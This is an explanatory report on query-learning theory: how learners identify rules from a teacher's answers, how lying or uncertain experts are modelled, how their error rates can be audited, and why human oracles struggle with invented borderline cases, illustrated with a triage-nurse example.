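# Learning from human experts who make mistakes or lie: what query-learning theory guarantees

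## Learning by asking a teacher who is always right

Query learning is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what machines can learn and how much data and computation they need. The learner chooses questions to ask a source of answers, called a "teacher" or an "oracle", whereas in most machine learning it receives labelled examples that it did not choose. Theorists count how many questions the learner needs to learn its target. In applications, the teacher is often a human expert, such as a physician whose knowledge someone wants to record in a form that a computer can use.

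The classical theorems assume that the teacher knows everything about the subject and answers every question correctly. No human expert does, but the ideal case has to come first because the effect of a wrong answer depends on how the learner uses correct ones.

### Cases, hypotheses and two kinds of question

The model goes back to two papers by Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) dealt with one kind of target, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) then set out the general framework.

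The learner wants to identify an unknown set, the *target*. It knows in advance which sets the target could be, and these sets form the *concept class*. Its current guess is the *hypothesis*. In Angluin's poker example, the target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, and the learner, who does not know the rules, must find a description of that set.

A *membership query* asks about one case, such as whether a particular hand with a pair of twos beats one with a pair of jacks. Here the teacher answers no. An *equivalence query* proposes a whole hypothesis, such as "all pairs of hands in which the first contains two or three cards of equal value". If the hypothesis is exactly right, the teacher says yes. Otherwise the teacher says no and gives a *counterexample*, a case on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. The twos against the jacks would be a counterexample,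 because that pair of hands fits the hypothesis but the first hand loses. So would a queen-high hand against a jack-high one, because the first hand wins but the pair doesn't fit the hypothesis. The learner cannot choose which counterexample it gets, and Angluin requires a method to work even if the teacher always picks the least helpful one.

*Exact identification* means that the learner always stops and gives one final answer, which must describe the target exactly. An efficient learner must also do this in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the target and of the counterexamples.

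The two kinds of query together are enough to learn the finite-state machines in the 1987 paper. Angluin calls someone who can answer both a "minimally adequate teacher". Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that the algorithm, L*, has many applications in the design and verification of computer systems.

### Learning one rule from start to finish

Suppose a triage nurse sends a patient straight to a doctor exactly when the patient has both a fever and a stiff neck. The nurse has never stated this rule and simply recognises the patients. An interviewer who wants to learn the rule records four features: fever (x1), stiff neck (x2), cough (x3) and rash (x4). Each case is a string of four digits, so 1010 stands for a patient with only a fever and a cough. The target rule is "x1 and x2".

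This rule is a very small *monotone DNF* formula, which is an "or" of terms, where each term is an "and" of variables and no variable is negated. A second term would add another reason to see the doctor, as in "(x1 and x2) or x3". Because nothing is negated, an extra symptom can never turn a yes into a no.

Angluin's algorithm, adapted from one that Leslie Valiant published in 1984, starts from the empty hypothesis that no patient goes to the doctor. The learner submits this as an equivalence query. The nurse says no and gives a counterexample, say 1111, a patient with all four symptoms. To find out which symptoms matter, the learner switches the variables off one at a time and asks a membership query after each change. A variable stays off if the answer is still yes and goes back on if the answer is no.

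| Case asked about | Correct answer | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 0111 | no | keeps x1 |
| 1011 | no | keeps x2 |
| 1101 | yes | drops x3 |
| 1100 | yes | drops x4 |

That leaves 1100, which the learner reads as the term "x1 and x2". The learner adds this term to the hypothesis and asks a second equivalence query. The nurse says yes. The interview took two equivalence queries and four membership queries.

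One pass over the variables is enough because the target is monotone. If removing the fever has turned a yes into a no, removing it from a patient with even fewer symptoms would also give a no, so no variable needs a second test. The variables left at the end form a prime implicant, a term that guarantees membership but would no longer do so if any variable were removed. In a monotone formula without redundant terms, the prime implicants are exactly the terms. Each counterexample therefore yields one new term of the target, using at most n membership queries, where n is the number of variables. For a target with m terms, the learner needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries, the last of which gets a yes, and at most mn membership queries.

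For the target "(x1 and x2) or x3", the learner finds the terms one by one. Starting from 1111, it drops the fever, because the cough alone is still enough to send the patient to the doctor. It then drops the stiff neck, keeps the cough and drops the rash, which leaves the term "x3". The next counterexample must be a patient not covered by this hypothesis, perhaps 1101, and three more membership queries reduce that case to "x1 and x2". In total, the learner uses three equivalence queries and seven membership queries, within the limits of three and eight.

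At every stage of both runs, the hypothesis covers only cases that belong to the target, so every counterexample is a target case that it does not yet cover. The algorithm relies on this because it can add terms but not remove them.

### Why the learner needs both questions

Learning from membership queries alone can be extremely slow. Angluin's proof makes the task like guessing a password. In an example with twenty symptoms arranged in ten pairs, the learner already knows that a patient with both symptoms of any pair goes to the doctor. The rule has one more term, which contains one symptom from each pair, but the learner does not know which symptoms, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates for that term.

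If a patient has both symptoms of some pair, the answer is yes whatever the hidden term is, so asking about that patient is useless. If the patient has no complete pair and lacks both symptoms of some pair, the answer is always no. The only informative patients have exactly one symptom from each pair, and a no answer for such a patient eliminates only one candidate. In the worst case the learner needs 1,023 questions, and with fifty pairs instead of ten it would need more than a quadrillion. Equivalence queries do not help if the teacher answers only yes or no, because each wrong guess also eliminates only one candidate.

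If the learner can ask for counterexamples, however, it needs only one to find the hidden term. It proposes the ten known pairs as its hypothesis. The only counterexample is the patient with exactly the symptoms in the hidden term, so the teacher must reveal the term by presenting that patient.

Equivalence queries alone also fail, for a less obvious reason. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can identify all DNF formulas from them, and the hard targets in the proof are monotone. The proof uses a teacher who is truthful but as unhelpful as possible. For every DNF hypothesis of manageable length, there is either a case with very few variables on that satisfies it or a case with very few off that does not, and the teacher returns that case as the counterexample. But nearly all the candidate targets are false when very few variables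 are on and true when very few are off, so the counterexample refutes the hypothesis but eliminates almost none of the other candidates. With membership queries, the learner could test altered versions of the counterexample, as the interviewer did with 1111. The theorem depends on the learner writing its hypotheses as DNF formulas, and it leaves open whether the same class is learnable under a weaker standard of success.

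The usual weaker standard is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner receives a sample of correctly labeled cases drawn from a probability distribution it does not know. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases from the same distribution. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the chance of producing a rule that misjudges more than 5% of cases must be at most 1%. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε allows for cases so rare that the sample will probably not contain them. A PAC learner must succeed whatever the distribution is, but its guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the sample, so a rule learned from one clinic's patients may do badly on another's. In some versions, the learner may also ask membership queries. Textbooks credit the definition to Valiant's 1984 paper, but Hanneke, Velegkas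 and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that in Valiant's original model, the learner saw only positive examples, could ask membership queries, and was not allowed any false positives.

### The domain expert as teacher

The model closely fits one practical job, building ontologies. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a field, together with logical statements about how its terms relate. Medicine has some very large ones. Ontology engineers know the formal language but usually not the field, while domain experts know the field but usually not the formal language. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (Ozaki, 2021) describes the engineer as the learner, the domain expert as the teacher, and an ontology that captures the expert's knowledge as the target.

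A "case" is now a statement, and it belongs to the target if it follows from the ontology. In one of Ozaki's examples, the membership query is "is every case of penicillamine nephropathy a renal disease?" Penicillamine nephropathy is a kidney disease caused by the drug penicillamine, and a specialist can answer the question without knowing any logic. *Learning Ontologies with Epistemic Reasoning* (2019) gives a more everyday example, whether Bossa Nova is a Brazilian music style.

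The number of such questions the engineer needs depends on what the ontology can express. If it contains only statements of the form "every A is a B", the engineer can ask about every pair of names. That takes at most nine questions for three names and 90,000 for three hundred, which is polynomial growth but too many questions for a specialist to answer in practice. If the language also allows implications such as "whatever is both A and B is also C", the number of possible statements grows exponentially. Ozaki uses a pairing construction much like the one with the twenty symptoms to show that membership queries alone no longer suffice in polynomial time. Adding equivalence queries makes polynomial-time learning possible again.

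Even with a perfect teacher, elicitation can fail because the language is too rich. *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies* (Konev, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) studies EL, a language that also has expressions like "has a degree in something". It proves that no learner can identify every EL ontology with polynomially many queries of polynomial size, even using both kinds of query. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist if the right-hand side of each implication has to be a single name.

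The positive results, on the other hand, ask a great deal of the expert. Konev, Ozaki and Wolter (2016), in *A Model for Learning Description Logic Ontologies Based on Exact Learning*, are unusually open about how much. They assume that:

- the expert knows the domain's ontology and its vocabulary, without being able to formalise or communicate the ontology;
- the expert can communicate the vocabulary, and the engineer understands it in the same way (and knows nothing else about the domain);
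- the expert answers the engineer's queries truthfully;
- the engineer has some way to find out whether the hypothesis is complete and, if it is not, to get an example of what it lacks.

The set-up also assumes a single expert with one fixed target, so all the answers, whenever the expert gives them, fit a single ontology. It does not cover experts who disagree with each other, or an expert who changes their mind.

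Konev, Ozaki and Wolter acknowledge that finding the right vocabulary is a major problem in itself, but they assume it is solved so that they can study the logical part of the communication separately. They also try to make the questions easier. Experts are often more comfortable with data than with logical relations between complex concepts, so the engineer in this model presents a small set of data and asks whether a certain answer to a query follows from it. The completeness check is harder to simplify because the expert must judge an entire hypothesis, and Angluin doubted in 1988 that a domain expert could do that correctly.

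Under the third assumption, the teacher must be both honest and knowledgeable, because the theorems need correct answers. Papers tend to mention only honesty, as in the title of the survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), but that survey also describes the expert as having "perfect knowledge of the domain". Honesty alone is not enough because an honest specialist with a false belief can give the learner the same wrong answer as a liar who knows better.

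### Changing one answer

The effect of a wrong answer depends on whether the nurse wrongly says yes or wrongly says no. Suppose first that the nurse wrongly says no to the last question, about 1100. The learner keeps the rash and adopts "x1 and x2 and x4". This rule is too narrow, but every patient it covers belongs with the doctor. As long as the equivalence queries get correct replies, those replies will reveal the patients the rule misses, and the learner will reach the right rule after some extra questions.

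A wrong yes does more damage. The second question was about 1011, the patient with a fever, a cough and a rash but no stiff neck. The correct answer is no, but this time the nurse, tired or distracted by the rash, says yes, and the learner drops the stiff neck. It then asks about 1001, gets a correct no and keeps the cough. It asks about 1010, gets another correct no and keeps the rash. The interview ends with the term "x1 and x3 and x4".

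Although three of the four answers were correct, the learner has discarded one of the two relevant symptoms and kept both irrelevant ones. The last two answers could not correct this because both were about patients without a stiff neck. The resulting rule is wrong about four of the sixteen possible patients. It wrongly sends 1011 to the doctor and misses 1100, 1101 and 1110.

A correct reply to the next equivalence query repairs at most part of this. If the counterexample is 1100, the learner adds "x1 and x2", and its hypothesis becomes "(x1 and x3 and x4) or (x1 and x2)". The hypothesis is now wrong only about 1011, the patient about whom the nurse said yes, so the next counterexample must be 1011. The algorithm can only add terms, so it has no step for handling this. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997), Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues studied what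 a learner should do instead.

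## Describing and measuring how the expert errs

Before choosing a method, an interviewer has to state what kind of bad answers the expert may give, because each guarantee holds for only one error model. Small differences between models can decide whether learning is possible at all. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) analysed a game of Twenty Questions in which the answerer may lie in up to a fixed fraction of the answers, and the questioner must identify the object with certainty. If the limit applies at every point in the game, the questioner can win whenever the fraction is below one half. If it applies only to the final total, the threshold is one third, and if the answerer sees all the questions before answering any, it drops to one quarter. So if an expert may lie in up to 30% of all answers, an interviewer can still learn the truth by asking questions one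 at a time, but not by showing the expert the whole list first.

An error model must specify what form the expert's bad answers take, whether asking again would change them, which cases tend to get them, and how many there can be.

### What a bad answer looks like

A dermatologist who looks at a photograph of a rash and says "I don't know" has given an *omission*. If she names the wrong disease, these theorems call her answer a *lie*, even if she believes it. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives examples of both. Its learner asks a person which of two products they prefer, in order to work out conditional preferences such as "white wine with fish, red with meat". Omissions occur when people skip a question or don't know the products, and lies occur when they misunderstand a question or get annoyed and answer wrongly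 on purpose.

A learner can see which question the expert left unanswered, but not which answer was a lie. Suppose the interviewer has narrowed the triage nurse's rule down to "fever and stiff neck" or "fever, stiff neck and rash". These rules disagree about only two of the sixteen possible patients, 1100, who has just the fever and the stiff neck, and 1110, who also has a cough. If the nurse omits one of these answers, the other still identifies the correct rule. But a single lie can leave both rules possible. If the nurse says yes to 1100 and no to 1110, the interviewer knows that one answer is wrong, since an extra symptom never turns a yes into a no, but cannot tell which. The no is the lie if the shorter rule is correct, and the yes is the lie if the longer rule is.

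*Learning from Different Teachers and Imperfect Queries* (Kriķis, 1998) describes several models in which the learner partly knows where the bad answers are. In one, errors occur only near the boundary of the concept, as with a radiologist who is unreliable only on borderline scans. In another, the "consistently ignorant teacher", the expert cannot say "I don't know" when the answer follows from earlier answers, so a nurse who has sent 1100 to the doctor cannot say it about 1110. Errors can also be one-sided. If a cautious nurse may send healthy patients to the doctor but never turns a sick one away, the interviewer can trust every "no".

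### Whether asking again helps

An error is *persistent* if the expert gives the same wrong answer every time the same question comes up. For example, a physician who learned an outdated diagnostic criterion will keep applying it. Other errors are slips that vary each time the question is asked, as when the physician mishears it on a bad phone line. If slips are independent, the learner can correct for them by repeating the question and taking the majority answer, though this requires extra questions. Repeating the question does not help with persistent errors.

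Angluin and colleagues assume throughout that errors are persistent, and they point out that this is the safe assumption. If an expert's answers can change, the learner can record the first answer to each question and reuse it, so any method that withstands persistent errors also withstands slips. Changeable answers can only add information, because two different answers to one question show that one of them is wrong. Alanazi and colleagues treat persistence as a practical policy of never asking the same question twice, since people find repetition annoying. Memory probably also makes errors more persistent, because an expert who slipped the first time may repeat the slip to stay consistent.

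### Where the errors fall

Suppose an expert is wrong about one case in a hundred. If those cases are chosen at random, a learner that asks a hundred questions will get about one wrong answer on average, and has a 37% chance of getting none. But an adversary who chooses the cases could make all hundred answers wrong, provided there are at least ten thousand cases to choose from. So a learner can tolerate only a much lower error rate when an adversary places the errors.

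Theorists have worked out the size of this gap for PAC learning, where the learner receives random examples. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, wanted to assume nothing about the errors, which might come from an "occasionally faulty teacher" or bad equipment. In their model, an adversary controls each example with a fixed probability η. The adversary knows the target and everything the learner has done so far, and can substitute any example. They prove that for the learner to succeed, η must stay below ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the error allowed in the final rule.

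The proof uses two rival rules that differ only on rare cases. Genuine evidence for the true rule makes up a share (1 − η)ε of the positive examples, and the adversary's fake evidence for the rival makes up a share η. These shares are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), and the examples then look the same whichever rule is true. The negative examples work the same way. For a rule that is 90% accurate, the limit on η is about 9%. If the errors instead flip labels at random, learners can tolerate error rates close to one half for some concept classes.

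Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compared an adversary who may corrupt a random subset of the examples with one who also chooses the subset. This is roughly the difference between an expert who lapses at random moments and one who picks the moments. Choosing the subset gives the adversary essentially no advantage against efficient learners that must succeed under every distribution of cases. Against efficient learners that need to succeed under only one fixed distribution, the advantage can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies). For any factor r, Blanc and colleagues construct a concept class that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy when the subset is random, but that no efficient algorithm can learn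 to even 51% accuracy when the adversary chooses the subset, despite an error rate r times lower.

### How many errors there can be

A total count of errors, called the error budget ℓ, suits an expert with a few fixed false beliefs, like a botanist who always confuses the same five species. When each case brings a new chance of error, a rate is more suitable. For example, a tired radiologist might misjudge one scan in fifty, however many she reads.

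A model can also limit the share of answers that are wrong, either over the whole interview or at every point during it. The difference matters when an expert takes half an hour to understand what the interviewer wants, and so may get nearly everything wrong at first and everything right later. With a 10% limit over 200 answers in total, the first 20 can all be wrong, but if the limit has to hold at every point, at most 2 of those 20 can be.

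A small example shows why limiting only the total number of lies fails when the limit is one third of the answers. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, the interviewer has 30 questions, and the expert may lie ten times. Any useful yes/no question separates one diagnosis from the other two, and the expert gives the answer that fits the two. Each answer then counts as a lie against only one diagnosis. To rule out a diagnosis, the interviewer needs eleven answers against it, which leaves at most 19 for the other two. The expert can split those so that neither gets more than ten, and both diagnoses survive. If the one-third limit had to hold after every answer, however, the expert could not lie in either of the first two answers, and two true answers are enough to identify the diagnosis.

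Nader Bshouty's survey, *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, lists nine models of a dishonest teacher. Eight combine either omissions or lies with one of four limits, and the ninth is a one-sided version of any of these. All nine have persistent and non-persistent forms.

| Limit on bad answers | Name if they are omissions | Name if they are lies | An expert who might fit |
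|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer goes wrong with a fixed probability | Incomplete | Malicious | A tired reader of X-rays |
| At most ℓ in total | Limited Incomplete | Limited Malicious | A botanist with five blind spots |
| At most a share p of the answers, at every point | Incomplete Prefix-Bounded Error Fraction | Prefix-Bounded Error Fraction | An expert with occasional, evenly spaced lapses |
| At most a share p of the answers, by the end | Incomplete Globally Bounded Error Fraction | Globally Bounded Error Fraction | An expert who starts badly and improves |
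| Any of the above, but only where the correct answer is of a certain kind | E-Sided | E-Sided | A nurse who errs only on healthy patients |

The meaning of "malicious" varies between sources. In the table's Malicious model, errors arrive at a known rate, which other authors call random error or classification noise. Angluin and colleagues study the adversary in the Limited Malicious model. Kearns and Li use the word for errors that arrive at random but can have any content. From here on, this report uses the word as Angluin and colleagues do.

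### What "malicious" means

The expert may answer a *malicious membership query* with a lie, and the theorems assume that the lies fall wherever they hurt the learner most, within the error budget ℓ. "Malicious" describes where the lies fall, whatever the expert's motives. If the learner uses no randomness, Angluin and colleagues note, the adversary might as well choose all the wrong cases before the interview begins. A saboteur could draw up such a list, but an honest expert with a few false beliefs would give the same answers if those beliefs happened to concern the cases on which the learner most depends. The nurse who wrongly answers yes about 1011, the patient without a stiff neck, could be trying to discredit the project or could once have seen a similar patient nearly die.

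Kriķis describes the situation as learning from two teachers. One answers membership queries truthfully, but about a concept that differs from the target on a limited set of exceptions. The other answers equivalence queries and knows the target.

A guarantee that holds for the worst placement of errors also holds for every milder one. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) make the same point about the related problem of corrupted inputs, where the corruption might come from random mistakes or from a manager who steers bonuses to friends.

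No guarantee covers an expert who can lie without limit. Such an expert can answer every question as though some other rule in the concept class were the true one, and membership queries will never reveal the deception. Unanswered questions alone can also make exact learning impossible, as Alanazi and colleagues prove for their preference learner. They consider products with n yes/no features, where the preference about each feature may depend on up to k others. Exact learning is impossible if an adversary can choose 2^(n−1−k) questions for the person to leave unanswered. With ten features and k = 2, that is 128 of the 5,120 possible questions, or 2.5%. The adversary picks all the questions about one feature for one combination of values of the k features it depends on, so the learner cannot detect whether the person's preference is reversed in that case.

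### Why lies are at least as hard as omissions

Any method that withstands ℓ lies also withstands ℓ omissions. The learner can replace each "I don't know" with a made-up answer, such as no, and reuse that answer if it asks the same question again. The expert omits answers for at most ℓ cases, so at most ℓ cases get a wrong answer. The method's guarantee covers that many lies, so the learner still finds the target.

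Angluin and colleagues give this argument for what they call the strict model, where the final hypothesis must be correct even on the cases the expert could not answer. The argument also covers an expert who mixes omissions and lies, as long as their combined number stays within the budget.

The trick does not work in reverse, because the assistant would have to know which answers were lies to turn them into omissions. Angluin and colleagues left open whether every class that can be learned efficiently despite omissions can also be learned efficiently despite lies, but they constructed a class that takes far more queries to learn with lies than with omissions. In practice, an interviewer who removes the "don't know" box from a questionnaire forces the expert to fill the gaps with answers, as the assistant does, and can't tell which of those answers are wrong.

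### Auditing the expert

Most of the theorems assume that the learner knows the numerical value of each limit in the table, or at least an upper bound on it. Kearns and Li ask only for an upper bound, because they expect the true error rate to vary somewhat with time. The interviewer can count omissions directly. The obvious way to measure lies is an audit, in which the interviewer asks questions whose answers are already known and counts the mistakes.

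Suppose the interviewer draws 300 audit questions at random and the expert gets them all right. If the expert's true error rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The interviewer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. For a perfect score, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a mistake. One mistake among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

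### A rate is not a count

The theorems about malicious queries require the budget ℓ, which is a count, and converting an error rate to a count depends on the number of possible cases. The nurse's four symptoms give sixteen cases, so one wrong answer is an error rate of 6.25%. With 20 yes/no variables there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, and 1% of them is about 10,500. An expert with a perfect audit score could still be wrong about 10,000 cases. Each additional variable doubles that number, while the audit result stays the same.

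Directly auditing the expert's answers is an impractical way to confirm that only a few are wrong. To be 95% confident that the expert is wrong about at most ten of the million or so cases, the interviewer would have to audit about 250,000 of them and find no mistakes.

Angluin and colleagues' definition of the budget helps a little, because it counts only the wrong cases that come up in a single run. If the errors fall at random, a run of 500 questions at an error rate of 1% will contain about five wrong answers, and more than ten in only about one run in a hundred. A budget of ten would then be reasonable. But the malicious model was meant to avoid assuming that errors fall at random. An adversary with 10,500 wrong cases could make all 500 answers wrong. An audited rate yields a usable budget only if the interviewer has separate reason to believe that the errors do not cluster where the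 learner asks.

### How an audit can mislead

People usually consult an expert because nobody else has the answers, and without known answers there is nothing to audit against. What remains are settled cases, such as patients whose diagnosis a later biopsy confirmed. Those are probably easier than the open ones, so the measured error rate is likely to be too low. Agreement from a second expert is only weak evidence, because two people who trained on the same textbook can share its mistakes. (Whether anyone can estimate the error rates of people who supervise AI systems is itself in dispute.)

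An expert may also recognise the audit questions, especially if they come from a textbook. An honest expert might then answer them more carefully than the rest. A saboteur will answer them correctly and lie elsewhere, so 300 correct answers are no evidence about the other questions. The interviewer can make the audit questions harder to recognise by wording them like the others and scattering them through the session. Scattering them also helps to catch an expert whose answers get worse during the session.

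An expert can be wrong without lying or noticing the mistake, and this failure is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the true rule is still "fever and stiff neck", but the interviewer now records 20 symptoms, and the nurse sincerely believes that nobody with fewer than four symptoms needs a doctor. This belief is wrong in exactly 19 cases: the patient with only a fever and a stiff neck, and the 18 patients with one further symptom. An audit of 300 random cases will miss all 19 with a probability of 99.5%.

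The interviewer runs Angluin's algorithm, starting from a patient with all 20 symptoms and switching them off one at a time. The nurse answers the first 18 questions correctly, which leaves four symptoms. The last two questions are therefore about patients with three symptoms, and the nurse wrongly says no to both. The interviewer gets a term of four symptoms instead of two. Unless a reliable check corrects it, the resulting rule excludes 196,608 of the 262,144 possible patients who should see the doctor.

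The nurse was wrong about 0.002% of all cases but gave wrong answers to 10% of the learner's questions, because the algorithm works down to the smallest cases that still belong to the target. An audit's bound, like a PAC guarantee, holds only for the distribution that supplied the cases. A better audit would sample from the questions the learner asked and check those answers by a slower or more expensive method, if one exists. Here the interviewer would have only 20 answers to check and would find the last two wrong.

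## Choosing questions that people can answer reliably

An expert who judges real cases well can still fail on cases that an algorithm makes up. Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported this problem in their 1992 paper, *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*, after they had people answer questions from an algorithm that was learning to tell two handwritten digits apart.

### A blur between a 5 and a 7

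Baum had designed the algorithm to train neural networks. In an earlier test, Baum and Lang used computer-generated target networks, so no person had to answer queries. They had good reason to try queries, because backpropagation, the usual way of training a network on examples, was stuck at about 90% accuracy on the larger targets after 150 hours of computing.

With people, the target was simpler. It was a *halfspace*, a rule that computes a weighted sum of an image's pixel values and labels the image "7" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The learner starts with a real 5 and a real 7 and considers the series of images that gradually turns one into the other. The correct label changes somewhere along that series. With a perfect oracle, the learner can find the place by binary search, asking about the middle image, then about the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. Each search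 yields one point on the plane that separates the digits, and enough points determine the plane.

Lang and Baum expected people to make mistakes if they had to type a label for every image that flashed up. They instead let the person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability", according to their description quoted in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015). Later accounts often leave out this procedure. Angluin and colleagues write that people gave very inconsistent answers about a random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7, and *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011) cites the experiment as an example of users being asked to label a fusion of two digits and being unable to.

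The query learner did worse than four of the five methods it was compared with. Three of the four learned from additional labelled images. The fourth kept the learner's first guess, a plane halfway between the two starting images and perpendicular to the line connecting them, and did significantly better without any further answers. The query learner beat only a randomly tilted plane through the midpoint.

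Lang and Baum suggested that finding the boundary image was beyond human competence. Many researchers concluded more broadly that membership queries are useless in practice, which Bary disputes. Finding the boundary between two digits is an unintuitive task, and other questions would have suited people better. The query learner also did not use the extra labelled images that three of its competitors received. Both objections seem right, so the result is evidence only against asking people to find the boundary between images of digits.

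It is still unclear whether the question or the images caused the trouble in 1992. Huijser and van Gemert (2017), in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, kept the question and changed the images. They used a generative network to produce a row of realistic pictures in which, say, a 0 turns into an 8, and asked people to mark where the change happens. They report that people can do this effectively, which suggests that the images were at least part of the problem. Their large comparisons used a trained classifier in place of a person. In these, boundary marks raised the average accuracy over 150 questions from 79% to 83% on photographed house numbers, and from 96% to 97% on cleaner handwritten digits. Huijser and van Gemert warn that this substitute may be unrealistic close to the boundary, where people may not agree with the official label. *Textual Membership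 Queries* (2018) also simulates the labeller, because every run generates new sentences and labelling them by hand would take too much work.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports a larger experiment, this one with people. The researchers generated ambiguous images of digits and asked 400 participants to name the digit they saw in each of 500 images. They discarded 154 participants, more than a third, because of their answers to check questions. The remaining 116,715 answers cover 19,943 images, or about six per image, and the researchers use them as a record of how people differ in what they see. If two people consistently read the same image differently, asking either of them again will not establish which digit it shows.

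### When only borderline answers are unreliable

Blum, Chalasani, Goldman and Slonim responded to the digit experiment in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (1998). They accepted that people cannot judge the blurs, but argued that this need not matter if nobody has to classify a blur in practice.

Write f(x) for the correct answer about case x, and d(x, y) for the distance between two cases. For a chosen radius r, the *boundary region* contains every case x for which some case y has d(x, y) ≤ r and f(y) ≠ f(x). The model then makes two assumptions:

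- Outside the boundary region the expert answers every membership query correctly. Inside it, the expert may answer wrongly or say "I don't know".
- Naturally drawn cases fall inside the boundary region with probability zero.

Under these assumptions, Blum and colleagues show how to learn the intersection of two halfspaces, such as a rule that admits a patient to hospital when two risk scores are both above their thresholds. Their algorithm extends an earlier one by Baum. They also study several kinds of monotone DNF formula.

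The second assumption makes the bad answers harmless. A PAC learner is judged only on natural cases, so if none of them falls in the boundary region, the final rule can be wrong everywhere in that region without losing accuracy. If 10% of real patients were borderline, two rules could agree everywhere outside the region but disagree on all of those patients, and no membership query would reliably tell the rules apart. The learner would have to rely on labelled examples alone, and many classes are much harder to learn that way.

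The assumption is plausible for digits, since most handwritten 5s do not look halfway between a 5 and a 7. It fits short rules badly. The triage nurse's rule is "fever and stiff neck", and the distance between two patients can be measured as the number of symptoms on which they differ. With r = 1, the boundary region contains the eight patients who have exactly one of the two symptoms. It also contains every patient who should see the doctor, because removing the fever changes the answer, so the second assumption would mean that no real patient needs the doctor.

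Yet the nurse finds these patients easy. The number of features that differ between two cases is a poor measure of how similar they look to an expert, so anyone who applies the model has to choose a distance that matches what the expert finds confusing.

### Staying close to real cases

The simplest way to avoid meaningless questions is to ask only about real cases. The learner gets a pool of unlabeled cases and chooses which ones the expert should label. Most practical work on active learning now does this, but it can be inefficient. Wang and Dughmi (2026) explain why with a geometric example in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*.

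If 1,000 real cases are spaced evenly around a circle and the target line cuts off exactly one of them, a learner that may ask only about real cases may need 999 questions to find it, because each "no" eliminates one candidate. The line continues beyond the circle, so a learner that may ask about invented points can quickly find some outside the circle on the far side of the line, then locate the line by binary search. In general, learning a halfspace in two dimensions to within an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels from a pool of real cases, but only about ln(1/ε) with invented cases. For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 labels against 7, before constant factors.

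Invented cases do not help with some classes. If the target is a short interval on a scale, asking about a point outside the interval gives no hint of where the interval is. Wang and Dughmi also assume that every answer is correct and leave noise to future work. Their comparison therefore shows how many fewer questions an interviewer could ask if the expert answered questions about invented cases as reliably as questions about real ones. The 1992 experiment is a reason to doubt that experts do.

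Awasthi and colleagues introduced *local membership queries*, which let the learner invent cases only by making small changes to real ones. A query is q-local if it differs from some example in the training sample in at most q features. With q = 0 this is ordinary PAC learning, and with q equal to the number of features the learner can ask about any case. Bary's thesis describes how this could work for translation, with the learner changing single words in a sentence it has already seen and asking for the new translation.

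Even queries that change only one feature of an example can help a learner. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) gives an algorithm for DNF formulas that takes a positive example, flips each feature in turn and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that feature belongs to the term. This works if the sample contains "evident" examples, which satisfy exactly one term and which no single flip can move to another term. The algorithm then tests the terms on a second sample and discards the false ones. Without queries, the same problem is at least as hard as learning decision trees, which researchers believe to be intractable.

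The same paper proves, however, that local queries cannot help to learn general DNF formulas or finite-state machines, the class for which Angluin's original algorithm is famous. This remains true even if the learner may change n^0.99 of the n features, which is 933 out of 1,000. Local queries would be useless, for example, if a form recorded every symptom a hundred times and the rule went by the majority of the entries. Changing a few entries would never change the answer, so the learner would already know what the expert would say.

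Local queries also conflict with the boundary model. A question close to a real case looks natural, but it can still be borderline. The algorithm for DNF formulas learns a feature's role exactly when flipping that feature changes the answer, so its most useful questions all lie within distance one of the boundary. If natural cases never fell there, the algorithm would have no evident examples to start from.

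For some tasks, natural-looking questions may be enough. Bary tried a variant of one-change questions on the sentiment of tweets, asking crowd workers for more information than the label, and got better results from fewer examples. Some invented cases also seem ordinary to the expert. *Learning Phonotactics from Linguistic Informants* (2024) describes a learner that selects or makes up words and asks a competent speaker whether each is acceptable. An English speaker who has never seen "blick" or "bnick" can easily say which could be an English word.

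### Comparing, grouping and confirming rules

An interviewer can also use real cases but ask the expert a different kind of question about them. Wang and Dughmi mention comparison queries as one of several formats that are arguably more realistic and easier to interpret than invented cases. For example, the interviewer could ask the nurse, "Which of these two patients needs a doctor more urgently?"

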